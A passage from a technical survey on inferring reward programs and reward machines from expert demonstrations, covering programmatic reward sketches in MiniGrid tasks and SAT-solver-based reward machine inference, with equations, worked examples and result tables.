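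The researchers compared the hybrid's guesses with those of 100 people on 16 scenarios. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the hybrid scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and it was closest to people when it tracked only two samples. Exact Bayesian inference over all the words scored 0.31, and proposals without filtering scored 0.30 to 0.32. The similarity between two halves of the human group was 0.44. The differences between methods are small, but the hybrid reached about the same accuracy as exact inference with far less computation.

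Filtering also partly made up for bad proposals. A crude proposal that completed a randomly chosen tower gave the true word an average probability of about 7%, which filtering raised to 12–16%.

Reward programs are much more complex than words, but the same method of proposing candidates and then checking them could work for DoorKey. Once the agent has picked up the key, the search could propose programs that mention keys and doors, then discard those that make the rest of the run look irrational. However, the letter model learned from English word frequencies, and there is no comparable body of reward programs to learn from.

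### Searching openly for goal programs

Later systems get their proposals from pretrained models instead. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers Python programs from one to three demonstrations in which a person moves objects with a remote-controlled robot. Each program reads a scene and returns goals, subgoals and constraints for a motion planner. A vision-language model proposes the programs, and the planner scores each one by how reasonable the demonstration would have been if that program were the person's true intention. The model then uses the scores to revise the weak programs and propose new ones.

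The score compares what the person did with what they could have done instead. A detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct route was available. If someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, the planner samples many ways of getting the mug there. The fewer of these keep the mug upright, the stronger the evidence that the person meant to. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use similar reasoning in their comparison with random actions.

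In simulation, the researchers tested the programs in new scenes and compared the system with a version in which the vision-language model refined its own programs without the planner's score:

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success with planner's score | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

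On four long tasks with a real robot arm's planner, the system's success rate in new scenes rose from 42% with one demonstration to 57% with three. Without the planner's score, the success rate with three demonstrations was 10%. The system inferred the right program for three of the four tasks, while the other versions inferred none correctly. The score had a large effect, though four tasks is a small sample.

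Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that their loop isn't true Markov chain Monte Carlo, because the probabilities of the model's revisions are unknown. The loop's weights therefore rank only the programs that the model generated.

Two related systems infer an agent's decision process or goal instead of a reward function. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model proposes programs for how an agent makes decisions, and the method weights them by how well they predict the agent's actions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) infers goals such as a particular pasta dish from what a cook does and says. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty is high enough to justify the interruption.

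The programs in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* are the closest of these to reward programs, but they are used with a planner, which requires only a test for success. To train a reinforcement learning agent on one, someone would still have to decide how much reward to give for each subgoal.

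## Fill in the numbers of a hand-written sketch

A reward program that names a task's subgoals must also assign a number to each one. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li have an engineer write a sketch of the program with holes for these numbers, which the computer fills in using expert demonstrations. The computer then searches over a few real numbers (five in DoorKey) instead of millions of programs. The engineer can narrow the search further with a symbolic constraint, a list of conditions that the numbers must satisfy.

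### The DoorKey sketch

In outline, the sketch for DoorKey looks like this, with ?1 to ?5 marking the holes:

```
reward(trajectory):
    look at the latest event
        reached the goal   ->  ?1
        unlocked the door  ->  ?2
        closed the door    ->  0 if ?3 × (times closed so far) + ?2 < 0
                               otherwise ?3
        picked up the key  ->  0 if the agent has already unlocked the door
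                               otherwise ?4
        dropped the key    ->  0 if the agent has already unlocked the door
                               otherwise ?5
        anything else      ->  0
```

The engineer also supplies a function that turns the latest state and action into one of these event names.

The rewards for the last three events depend on the agent's history. Picking up or dropping the key matters only before the agent unlocks the door, because the key has no use afterwards. The agent receives a penalty each time it closes the door, since ?3 is negative, but the penalties stop once their total would exceed the reward for unlocking. This limit keeps a half-trained agent from learning to avoid the door.

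The symbolic constraint has five conditions:

| Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal earns the most | ?1 is at least as large as every other hole |
| Dropping an unused key cancels the reward for picking it up | ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 |
| Unlocking the door comes second | ?2 is at least as large as ?3, ?4 and ?5 |
| Closing the door earns nothing or costs something | ?3 ≤ 0 |
| The penalty for closing the door is mild | ?2 + ?3 ≥ 0 |

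Zhou and Li print the last condition as ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, both here and in their later paper, presumably a misprint. With that sign, the penalty would be at least as large as the reward for unlocking. Unless the two were exactly equal, the sketch would cancel the penalty the first time the agent closed the door, so the agent would never be penalized for closing it.

Very different values can satisfy all five conditions. The values 1, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.3 do, and so do 1, 0.01, 0, 0 and −50, which give the agent almost no guidance and punish it severely for dropping the key.

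The right amounts also depend on facts about the environment that the engineer may not know. Zhou and Li give the example of a task with two routes from start to finish, one direct and one through an intermediate stage. Suppose an untrained agent completes the direct route 1% of the time. It reaches the intermediate stage half the time, but gets from there to the finish only once in a thousand attempts. The direct route is then 20 times as likely to succeed, and a generous reward for the intermediate stage would keep the agent on the worse route. An expert's demonstrations show which route to encourage.

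### Why gradients cannot pass through the program

The usual way to fit unknown numbers is gradient descent. It computes how a small change in each number would affect the score, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that improves it. This works for neural networks because their outputs change smoothly, but the output of a program with conditions can jump when a number changes only slightly.

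Suppose ?2, the limit on the total penalty, is 0.5 and an agent closes the door five times. If ?3 is −0.25, the program penalises the first two closings, for a total of −0.5. If ?3 is −0.26, a second penalty would exceed the limit, so the program penalises only the first closing and the total is −0.26. A gradient computed at −0.26 does not reflect this jump. Its ?2 component is also zero, although raising ?2 to 0.52 would restore the second penalty. Other sketches call functions that search the trajectory or keep lists of doors, and these functions have no useful derivatives either.

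Zhou and Li avoid the problem by keeping a probability distribution over the numbers and adjusting the distribution. For each hole, a Gaussian (a bell curve) has a mean, which is the current best guess, and a variance, which describes how widely to explore around it. If $h$ is a full set of hole values, $J(h)$ its score and $q_\varphi$ the distribution with parameters $\varphi$, then

$$\nabla_\varphi\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q_\varphi}[J(h)] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(h_k)\, \nabla_\varphi \log q_\varphi(h_k)$$

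The right-hand side needs the derivative of the Gaussian but not of the program, which only has to run. For example, a single hole might have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, with two samples, 0.2 with a score of 5 and 0.4 with a score of 3. The derivative of $\log q$ with respect to the mean is −10 at the first sample and +10 at the second. The estimate is (−50 + 30) / 2 = −10, which moves the mean down towards the higher-scoring sample.

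This estimate is noisy, and Zhou and Li use only 16 samples per round. Sixteen samples is reasonable for five or even twelve numbers, but would be far too few for the thousands of weights in a neural reward function.

### The sampler, the adversary and the agent

Ideally, the finished program would make the expert's behaviour exactly what a maximum-entropy agent would do. Such an agent maximises its return plus its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are:

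$$J_{RL}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[l(\tau)] + H(\pi)$$

where $l(\tau)$ is the total reward that program $l$ gives to trajectory $\tau$. The 2021 paper misprints this objective as return minus entropy, to be minimised, which would make the agent seek low rewards. The 2022 paper prints it correctly. In a deterministic environment, an agent that maximises this sum produces each trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{l(\tau)}$, as in the maximum-entropy model.

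An exact match may not exist, because the engineer's structure may be wrong or too coarse. Zhou and Li therefore look for a program whose favoured trajectories are hard to distinguish from the expert's. Three components train together: a sampler that holds the Gaussian over hole values, a neural reward $f$ that acts as the adversary, and an agent. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records a batch of trajectories.
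2. The most likely program, with the Gaussian's means in its holes, assigns rewards to these trajectories, and the agent trains on them.
3. The sampler draws 16 sets of hole values, and the algorithm runs each of the 16 programs on the same trajectories.
4. The neural reward trains to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's.
5. The sampler shifts towards programs that cause the neural reward to confuse the two.

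The fourth and fifth steps use the same formula. The estimated probability that a step came from the expert is

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + e^{l}}$$

where $f$ and $l$ are the rewards that the network and the program give to that step. For a whole trajectory, the algorithm multiplies these probabilities. AIRL's classifier has the same form, with the agent's action probability in place of $e^l$.

Suppose the network gives one of the expert's steps a reward of −0.1 and the program gives it −2. Then $D$, the classifier's probability that the step is the expert's, is 0.87. A program that also gives the step −0.1 lowers $D$ to 0.5, or even odds. The sampler therefore moves towards programs that reward the expert's steps as highly as the network does. A second term in its score favours programs whose high-reward trajectories the network rates as expert-like.

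### One batch for sixteen programs

The second term calls for trajectories from an agent that is optimal for the program under test, which would mean training 16 new agents in every round. The algorithm instead reuses the trajectories it already has and weights them by importance sampling. For program $l$, trajectory $\tau_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{l(\tau_i)} / \pi_A(\tau_i)}{\sum_j e^{l(\tau_j)} / \pi_A(\tau_j)}$$

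where $\pi_A(\tau_i)$ is the probability of the agent's choices along that trajectory. If the agent was equally likely to produce three trajectories, and the program gives them totals of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. A different program gives the same three trajectories different weights, and nobody has to train another agent.

The weights can't make up for a trajectory that the agent never produced, but this is less of a danger here than in a search over program structures, because the numbers change only slightly from round to round. Zhou and Li also prove, for a variant with two separate batches, that the estimate becomes accurate as the batches grow. This guarantee is of little practical use because the number of trajectories it requires grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability the agent gives to any possible trajectory. If the agent chooses some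 actions with a probability of only 1%, a 50-step trajectory can have a probability of $10^{-100}$.

To save computation, the algorithm runs the slow parts of the sketch once per trajectory with the holes still empty. For instance, the number of times the agent closed the door doesn't depend on the penalty, so the algorithm counts it once and then tries all 16 sets of values.

### Penalties for broken constraints

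In theory, any program that breaks the symbolic constraint has a prior probability of zero. But a Gaussian covers every real number, so it always gives some probability to forbidden values. The logarithm of zero would then make the sampler's score minus infinity, however good its means were.

Zhou and Li relax the rule so that only the means have to obey it. They rewrite each condition in the form $u(h) \le 0$ and add a penalty that works out as

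$$\log\left(1 + e^{\max(0,\,u(h))}\right)$$

multiplied by $10^8$. If the means satisfy the condition, the penalty is a constant and has no effect on the search. If ?4 is 0.3 and ?5 is −0.1, their sum exceeds the limit by 0.2, and the penalty pushes both numbers down. The algorithm can use ordinary gradients for this part, because the conditions are simple sums of holes and don't involve running the program. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the final numbers obey every condition, but an engineer can check that in seconds by substituting them.

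A less obvious adjustment may matter more. The network's rewards represent log-probabilities, which are never positive, whereas a useful program gives positive rewards for progress. The sampler therefore produces one additional number, which the algorithm subtracts from the program's reward at every step when it compares the program with the network. Zhou and Li leave this number out when they train the agent, on the grounds that it is constant. However, a constant reward per step can change the best behaviour when runs vary in length, as they do in DoorKey. The agent therefore learns from a slightly different reward than the one that best explains the expert. Subtracting the number would penalise each step and encourage the agent to finish quickly. Discounting has a similar effect, which may be why omitting the number did no visible harm.

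### Sketches for the harder tasks

Zhou and Li tested the method on three MiniGrid tasks, in which the layout changes from run to run and the agent sees at most a 7×7 grid of squares in front of it. In KeyCorridor, the agent must search several rooms for a key, unlock another room, and pick up a ball there. It can carry only one object, so it has to drop the key before picking up the ball. In ObstructedMaze, most doors are locked, the keys are inside boxes, and green balls block the way.

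A reward for opening doors helps an agent find the key in KeyCorridor, but an unlimited reward might teach it to go around opening doors instead. The sketch keeps a list of doors the agent has opened, gives a reward only for new ones, and stops when the agent has used up a budget. If $n$ is the number of doors opened so far, the condition for another reward is roughly

$$n \times (\text{penalty for a pointless move} - \text{reward per door}) + \text{reward for the key} > 0$$

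With a penalty of −0.05, a reward of 0.1 per door and 0.5 for the key, the agent can earn rewards for three doors.

The ObstructedMaze sketch is more elaborate still. At first it rewards many potentially useful acts, such as opening boxes and moving balls. When the agent unlocks a door, the program zeroes the rewards for every step since the last unlocking. It then assigns new rewards only to the acts that led to the unlocking, such as opening the box that held the right key and picking up the ball that blocked the door. Zhou and Li chose this design because individual acts in this maze are hard to judge until one of them leads to a result.

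### Results in MiniGrid

The main experiments used ten demonstrations per task. Zhou and Li trained the agent with two standard algorithms: PPO, a widely used general one, and AGAC, which also encourages the agent to explore. In all three tasks, their method needed fewer steps in the environment to produce good agents than the same kind of training on the built-in reward did.

GAIL and a related adversarial method called GAN-GCL, the two neural methods that ended near zero in DoorKey, also failed in KeyCorridor. In the 2022 experiments, they failed in all three tasks.

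The table gives the size of each problem and the smallest number of demonstrations that worked about as well as ten, in the 2021 paper and in its 2022 successor:

| Task | Holes | Training environment | Larger environment | Demonstrations, 2021 | Demonstrations, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 5 | 8×8 grid | 16×16 grid | 1 | 1 |
| KeyCorridor | 8 | 7×7 grid | 10×10 and 16×16 grids | 1 | 1 |
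| ObstructedMaze | 12 | 2 rooms | 9 rooms | 6 | 1 |

The 2021 method's performance in ObstructedMaze dropped sharply with fewer than six demonstrations. Zhou and Li suggest that this may be because the task is more complex.

As in DoorKey, the programs from the small versions of KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze transferred to the larger ones, where new agents needed fewer steps than agents trained on the built-in reward. KeyCorridor is a narrower test than the difference in grid size implies, because all three versions have three rows of rooms, so the larger grids have bigger rooms but no more doors. Zhou and Li expect the program to transfer only if the number of doors doesn't change too much, because the learned numbers fix how many doors can earn a reward. ObstructedMaze is a harder test because it goes from two rooms to nine.

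### Random numbers in the same sketch

Zhou and Li also tested how much the learned numbers matter. They filled the holes with random numbers that satisfied the constraint, using three random sets per task, and trained agents in the larger environments.

In the 16×16 DoorKey grid, agents trained with random numbers in the sketch performed better and needed fewer steps than agents trained with the built-in reward, though the learned numbers worked better still. In the 10×10 KeyCorridor, agents trained with random numbers needed more steps than those trained with the built-in reward, so a sensible sketch can slow training if its numbers are wrong. In the nine-room ObstructedMaze, agents trained with random numbers were competitive early on, but their performance then tended to decline, which did not happen with the learned numbers.

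Zhou and Li also tested the method in DoorKey without the constraint, so that the numbers came from the demonstrations alone. The agent trained about as fast as with the built-in reward, but more slowly than with the constraint. In KeyCorridor, they kept only the conditions on the sign of each number, such as "this reward is not negative", and dropped those that compare one number with another. Training was still faster than with the built-in reward but less stable than with the full constraint.

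### Symbolic reward machines

In 2022, Zhou and Li published a second version of the idea that replaces the free-form program with an automaton, which they call a symbolic reward machine. (*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* uses the same name for a different formalism, with fixed reward amounts and no holes.)

In Zhou and Li's version, a transition can depend on any yes-or-no test of the whole trajectory so far, and its reward can be a formula. Both can contain counters and holes. The DoorKey machine needs only two working nodes, one for before the agent unlocks the door and one for after, because a counter tracks how many times the agent has closed the door.

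An experiment in KeyCorridor shows what the counters and tests add. Zhou and Li first built an ordinary reward machine with hand-chosen rewards. It gave 1 for picking up the target and smaller amounts for steps such as opening and unlocking doors, and it took away 0.1 for closing a door or picking the key up again after unlocking. After 5 million steps, agents trained on it had learned nothing useful. When Zhou and Li added counters and tests without changing the rewards, agents began to learn. Changing two of the numbers by hand improved the results further, and learning the numbers from demonstrations gave the best results.

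The counters let the machine subtract what the agent has already earned from opening doors from the reward for finding the key. If the key is worth 0.5 and the agent has earned 0.3 from three doors, finding the key adds 0.2. Apart from discounting, the agent earns 0.5 in total for this stage however many doors it opened, so the door rewards give it some guidance while it searches, but it gains nothing from prolonging the search.

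### Fitting the machine to a neural reward

The successor also fits the numbers differently. In the 2021 algorithm, the program is part of the classifier, which is awkward because a program reads whole trajectories, whereas neural networks train most easily on batches of single steps. The new algorithm puts the neural reward between the program and the classifier. It's a hierarchical Bayesian method, meaning it treats the network's rewards as unknown quantities that depend on the machine's rewards, with Gaussian noise added.

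The network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, much as in AIRL. The sampler then chooses hole values that bring the machine's rewards close to the network's, by reducing the squared difference

$$\sum_t \big(l_t - f(s_t, a_t)\big)^2$$

where $l_t$ is the machine's reward at step $t$. The same term also pulls the network towards the machine. Finally, the agent trains on the machine with the most likely numbers, and the cycle repeats. Zhou and Li prove that the added noise doesn't change the ideal solution, in which the agent matches the expert and the network's reward equals the log-probability of the expert's actions.

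Because the fit uses the squared difference, the best constant reward for an event, without constraints or conditions, is the network's average reward over the steps where the event occurs minus its average over uneventful steps. If these averages are −0.2 for unlocking the door and −1.5 for uneventful steps, the hole for unlocking is filled with 1.3. The number measures how much more typical of the expert an event is than an uneventful step. Rewarding such events is useful for training, since experts always unlock the door and beginners rarely do. But the program would also reward a pointless habit of the expert's if the engineer had listed that habit as an event.

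With this method, a single demonstration was enough to succeed in all three tasks. Zhou and Li counted a run as successful if its average return reached 0.8 in DoorKey and KeyCorridor or 0.7 in ObstructedMaze. They add that such efficiency isn't unusual in inverse reinforcement learning, since GAIL has been similarly efficient in some control tasks.

The method needed constraints for the harder tasks. Without any, it still solved DoorKey, though in more steps, but it failed to produce good agents in KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. With constraints only on the signs of the numbers, it reached returns in both tasks similar to those with the full constraints, and in KeyCorridor it took fewer steps. Zhou and Li conclude that the stricter constraints had ruled out some good values. An engineer can therefore make the result worse by adding a plausible constraint.

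They also repeated the test with random numbers. In the 10×10 KeyCorridor, agents trained on randomly filled machines learned nothing, while the learned numbers produced a good agent in about as many steps as the built-in reward. The main results say that transfer saves a significant number of steps in KeyCorridor, so that advantage seems less certain on this grid.

### How much of the result comes from the sketch

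The failure of GAIL and GAN-GCL is weak evidence that programs are better than neural networks at representing rewards, because only Zhou and Li's method started with an engineer's knowledge of the task. In the 2022 experiments, Zhou and Li gave the baselines the same agents, network design and settings as their own method, which rules out some other explanations for the failure but doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison, which neither paper includes, would give a neural reward the same event names and counters as inputs.

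The tests within each sketch are more informative because they hold the engineer's knowledge constant. In DoorKey, much of the benefit comes from the structure and constraint, since even random numbers beat the built-in reward. In KeyCorridor, both structure and numbers matter, because the hand-set reward machine failed until Zhou and Li improved its structure, and the improved structure failed with random numbers. Learning from demonstrations therefore helps, although three random sets per task are a small sample.

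Random numbers are also a weak baseline. An engineer who can write one of these sketches can usually guess better numbers, and in KeyCorridor the guessed numbers did train agents once the sketch included the counters, though more slowly than the learned ones. With five to twelve holes to fill, an engineer could also try a few dozen sets of numbers and keep the one that trains the best agent. The papers don't compare their method with such a search, so we can't tell how much work the demonstrations save.

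The hand-written sketch also helps explain the success with a single demonstration. One trajectory can hardly teach a computer what a key is for, but it can help set a few numbers in a program that already encodes this. In DoorKey, an efficient expert never drops an unused key or closes the door, so its demonstration contains no examples of two of the five events. Information about those two events has to come from the constraint and from the agent's clumsy attempts, which the algorithm compares with the expert's demonstration.

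A structure can also be a poor choice in ways the training environment doesn't reveal. Zhou and Li wrote three machines for ObstructedMaze. The one that reassigns past rewards when a door opens did best in the two-room maze, but the two simpler machines did better when all three were moved to a nine-room maze. Zhou and Li suspect that the reassignment leaves too few rewards for an agent to learn from in a large maze. They used one of the simpler machines for their main transfer result, but an engineer who had seen only the small maze would have chosen the wrong one. The algorithm can't correct such a choice because it adjusts only the numbers. Both papers name reducing the human work of designing the structure as the next step.

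## Solve for a reward machine with a logic solver

An engineer who writes a sketch decides what the reward program has to remember, and the demonstrations only determine its numerical values. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, recover the memory itself. They assume that the expert is pursuing rewards from a reward machine, the automaton whose nodes track the stage of a task. The observer sees only how the expert acts in each state after each history, not the rewards, the active node or the labelling function. From this, a logic solver can work out the machine's nodes and transitions exactly, apart from differences that don't affect the expert's behaviour.

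### The same cell, a different choice

A small version of DoorKey is a corridor of three cells, with the key on the left, the door on the right and the agent starting in the middle. The agent steps left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It picks up the key by entering the left cell. Once it has the key, it earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the door cell.

The observer records only the agent's cell. The expert starts in the middle cell and usually goes left. When it returns to the middle after visiting the left cell, it usually goes right. The cell is the same both times, so the active node must have changed. If the record also showed whether the agent had the key, one node would be enough, because the expert's choice would depend only on the recorded state.

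Let a history $\tau$ be the sequence of states up to and including the current one, and let $u(\tau)$ be the node that the machine has reached by then. The expert's choice depends only on the current state and the node, so for two histories that end in the same state $s$,

$$\pi(a \mid s, \tau) \ne \pi(a \mid s, \tau') \text{ for some action } a \quad\Rightarrow\quad u(\tau) \ne u(\tau')$$

Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. The reverse doesn't hold, because different stages of a task can require the same action.

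The expert goes left usually rather than always because it follows the maximum-entropy model, which gives every action a nonzero probability and better actions a higher one. This randomness is not a problem because the rule compares probabilities, not individual choices.

### Boolean constraints

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. It either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. Shehab and colleagues describe the machine and the labelling function with two groups of variables:

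- $b_{jpi}$ is true if symbol $p$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$.
- $\ell_{pk}$ is true if state $k$ has symbol $p$.

Each node must have exactly one destination for each symbol, and each state must have exactly one symbol. The remaining conditions come from the negative examples. For each state $k$, the two groups combine into a matrix

$$(M_k)_{ji} = \bigvee_p \left(b_{jpi} \wedge \ell_{pk}\right)$$

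whose entry is true if entering state $k$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$. Multiplying these matrices along a history $\tau = (k_1, \dots, k_t)$ gives the node it leads to:

$$v_\tau = M_{k_t} \cdots M_{k_1} e_1$$

Here $e_1$ marks the starting node. Each negative example adds the condition $v_\tau \ne v_{\tau'}$.

In the corridor, suppose the machine has two nodes. Entering a cell can leave the active node as it is, swap the nodes, or send the machine to node 1 or to node 2 regardless. With three cells, there are 4³ = 64 possibilities, and the expert's behaviour narrows them down quickly:

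| What the observer knows | Machines left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 |
| One efficient run: middle, key, middle, door | 16 |
| The expert's policy after every history of up to 3 cells | 8 |
| The expert's policy after every history of up to 4 cells | 1 |

The efficient run gives one negative example, the change of direction in the middle cell. With histories of three cells, the observer also learns that the expert still heads for the key after visiting the door without it. With four, the observer sees that the expert stays at the door if it has the key and leaves if it doesn't, so the door cell can't lead from both nodes to the same node. Runs in which the expert bumps into a wall and enters the same cell twice rule out the machines that swap nodes at every visit. In the one remaining machine, the key cell leads to node 2 and the other two cells leave the node unchanged. A person still has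 to recognise that node 2 means "has the key".

### Filling in the rewards

The solver returns a machine without reward amounts, and the 2026 paper leaves those to earlier work. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, recover them by inverse reinforcement learning. Since the observer can now track the active node, the expert's policy becomes an ordinary function of state and node. The reward may depend only on the node $u$ and the symbol $L(s')$ of the next state. With a weight of 1 on entropy, the policy satisfies

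$$\log \pi(a \mid s,u) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\delta_r(u, L(s')) + \gamma V(s',u')\Big] - V(s,u)$$

where $V$ is the best achievable return plus entropy and $u'$ is the next node. The left side is known, and the unknown rewards $\delta_r$ and values $V$ appear only in sums, so this is a system of linear equations. It requires the transition probabilities $P$, which the first step does not.

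The amounts are not unique. Potential-based shaping with a potential that depends only on the node also produces a reward of the permitted form, so the observer can't tell whether the expert values the key for its own sake.

The corridor also shows that the first step can succeed and still leave the second without a solution. Neither the middle cell nor the door changes the node, so the solver may give both the same symbol. The machine would then have to give the same reward for entering the middle cell as for reaching the door, and in general no choice of rewards would reproduce the expert's behaviour. Giving every cell its own symbol avoids this but requires more variables.

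### How long the histories must be

The number of possible histories is unlimited, but the observer needs only those up to a certain length. If the environment has $|S|$ states and the machine has at most $u$ nodes, histories of length

$$|S| \cdot u^2$$

are enough. For a grid of 16 cells and two nodes, that is 64 steps.

To see why, suppose a wrong candidate fits all the histories up to this length and only a longer pair rules it out. As the true machine and the candidate run along each history in the pair, every step gives a triple: the cell, the true machine's node and the candidate's node. There are at most $|S| \cdot u^2$ such triples, so a history longer than the limit must repeat one. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that is still possible in the environment and ends in the same cell, with both machines in the same nodes as before. Repeating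 this brings both histories within the limit. The expert still acts differently after the two histories, while the candidate still puts them in the same node. The candidate therefore fails on a pair within the limit, which contradicts the assumption.

### What "enough" means

Beyond this length, more data cannot rule out any candidates, but several may remain. Some differ only in the names of nodes and symbols. Others differ in structure but are policy-equivalent, meaning that an expert pursuing either machine would act with the same probabilities after every history in that environment.

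One of the 2025 experiments shows how much such machines can differ. A robot has to stack three blocks in one arrangement and then in another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 on every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. The true machine has four nodes, but Shehab and colleagues recovered one with three, in which success and failure lead to the same node. The three-node machine predicts the expert's behaviour equally well, but reaching its final node doesn't necessarily mean the task was completed. When they allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same histories.

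In practice, histories much shorter than the bound are often enough. The true machine always satisfies its own negative examples, so if all the remaining candidates are renamings of one machine, that machine is the true one. In the corridor, this happened at length 4, while the bound is 12.

### Grid worlds and active queries

Shehab and colleagues (2026) tested the method in a 4×4 grid where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. In the first task, the robot travels back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. With histories of length 9, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true machine, and grouped the cells correctly without being given any labels.

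In the second task, the robot patrols four rooms in order. The machine has four nodes, so the bound on history length is 256 steps, but length 9 was again enough. All 36 solutions were renamings of the same machine. The 382,000 possible histories produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up 24.76 GB. The researchers therefore gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 for each final cell, and solving took about two hours. They consider lengths beyond 10 infeasible with this method.

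Most long histories add nothing, so the researchers also let the algorithm choose which ones to look at:

1. Solve the problem with short histories and take a sample of the machines that fit.
2. Look for pairs of slightly longer histories that about half of these machines send to the same node and half to different nodes.
3. Check how the expert acts after the 250 most evenly dividing pairs.
4. Add every pair with different actions as a constraint, then repeat with longer histories until only renamings remain.

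A pair eliminates about half of the machines if the expert's actions differ. If the actions are the same, it eliminates none, because the expert can take the same action at different nodes.

In the patrol task, the search began with 1,152 machines that fitted the histories of length 6. With a sample of 200 machines, only the 36 correct solutions remained by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials, while trials that used random pairs still had 378 machines on average. The negative examples now took up 0.147 GB. The total time fell only by half, to 59 minutes, because the first solve took 39 minutes. In the pickup task, the algorithm started from over 150,000 machines and found the right one by length 12 in all 15 trials. Random pairs had produced no useful constraints even at length 20.

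Such queries are easy when the expert is a program that can report its action probabilities after any history. A human demonstrator would have to follow a prescribed thirteen-step route many times before each answer. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses a related approach for tasks written in temporal logic.

### When the labels are known

In the 2025 paper, the observer knows the labelling function, so histories are sequences of symbols such as "A, A, B" and the solver only has to find the transitions. The search starts with one node and adds another whenever no machine fits, which guarantees the smallest solution.

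| Task | Labels | States | History length | Negative examples | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | known | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
| Patrol with a hallway | known | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements | known | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |
| Patrol, all histories | unknown | 16 | 9 | 414 million | 7,159 s |
| Patrol, active queries | unknown | 16 | 13 | 292,000 | 2,417 s |

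The same patrol task takes thousands of times longer to solve when the labels are unknown. The 2025 experiments were fast partly because of an assumption that repeating a symbol has no further effect, so "A, A, B" counts as "A, B". Without this assumption, the first task had 168,341 negative examples and took 7 seconds. The assumption suits tasks where the time spent at each stage doesn't matter.

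### When the rewards are visible

Much of the research on learning reward machines addresses an easier problem, in which the learner is given the reward at every step. This is ordinary programming by example, with the recorded rewards as the correct outputs. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) uses a SAT solver to find the smallest machine that reproduces all the recorded rewards.

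In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) learn the reward machine from an agent's own experience, with no expert. The agent can't see the whole state, so it uses the machine as memory. They search for a machine that splits the problem into parts that a policy without memory can solve. On three tasks, their method significantly outperformed the standard learning algorithms A3C, PPO and ACER.

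Visible rewards also make larger environments manageable. The method in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) took about 7 minutes with 1,000 trajectories from a 25×25 grid, and 70 minutes with 10,000. Without its two rules for removing unnecessary inputs, it still hadn't solved the larger problem after 48 hours.

Even these methods can fail when labels are wrong. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without hitting an obstacle, but it is mistaken about where the obstacle is. Two runs then have the same symbols, "coffee, obstacle, office", though only one earned a reward, so no reward machine can produce both results.

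### Finite samples and noisy experts

The exact method assumes that the observer knows the expert's probabilities. An observer who has only demonstrations must estimate them by counting, and two estimates nearly always differ a little even when the true probabilities are equal. If every such difference counted as real, almost every pair of histories would be a negative example.

Shehab and colleagues (2025) therefore accept a pair only if the difference is too large to be a likely accident. If the expert has been in a state $n$ times after a given history, and $|A|$ is the number of actions, then

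$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat\pi - \pi \rVert_1 > \epsilon\big) \le \left(2^{|A|} - 2\right) e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$$

where the left side measures the total error over all actions. They set $\epsilon$ to half the difference between the two estimates and accept the pair if the two error probabilities add up to no more than a chosen limit. With four actions and a limit of 5%, an expert that always goes left after one history and always right after the other needs 13 visits for each. If it goes left 70% of the time after one and 50% after the other, and otherwise right, each history needs 317 visits.

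In the task with three block arrangements, 1,000 simulated demonstrations left 24 possible machines, 5,000 left four, and a million left only the true one under two names. In the task with the forbidden arrangement, a million demonstrations ruled out no more machines than 1,000 had. The expert acts at random after entering the forbidden arrangement, so the histories that would rule out the remaining wrong machines are very rare.

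Some false pairs still get through, and a single one can make the constraints contradictory. The researchers therefore use a variant called weighted MAX-SAT, which requires a valid machine but only tries to satisfy as many negative examples as possible. Their largest test was a simulated robot arm that touches three coloured targets in order, with 17.4 million states after they divided its angles and speeds into bins. A million demonstrations produced 1,472 negative examples, of which about 28 were false. The ordinary solver found no machine. The variant found two, each appearing twice under different labels, and the researchers got the same two when they used the true machine to remove the false pairs.

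This works because the false pairs were few and scattered, but it would not work for a systematic habit. Suppose a person in the corridor always pauses to look around on first entering the middle cell, but not later. The difference is real and appears in every demonstration, so the solver has to add a node for "has been here before", although the habit has nothing to do with the task.

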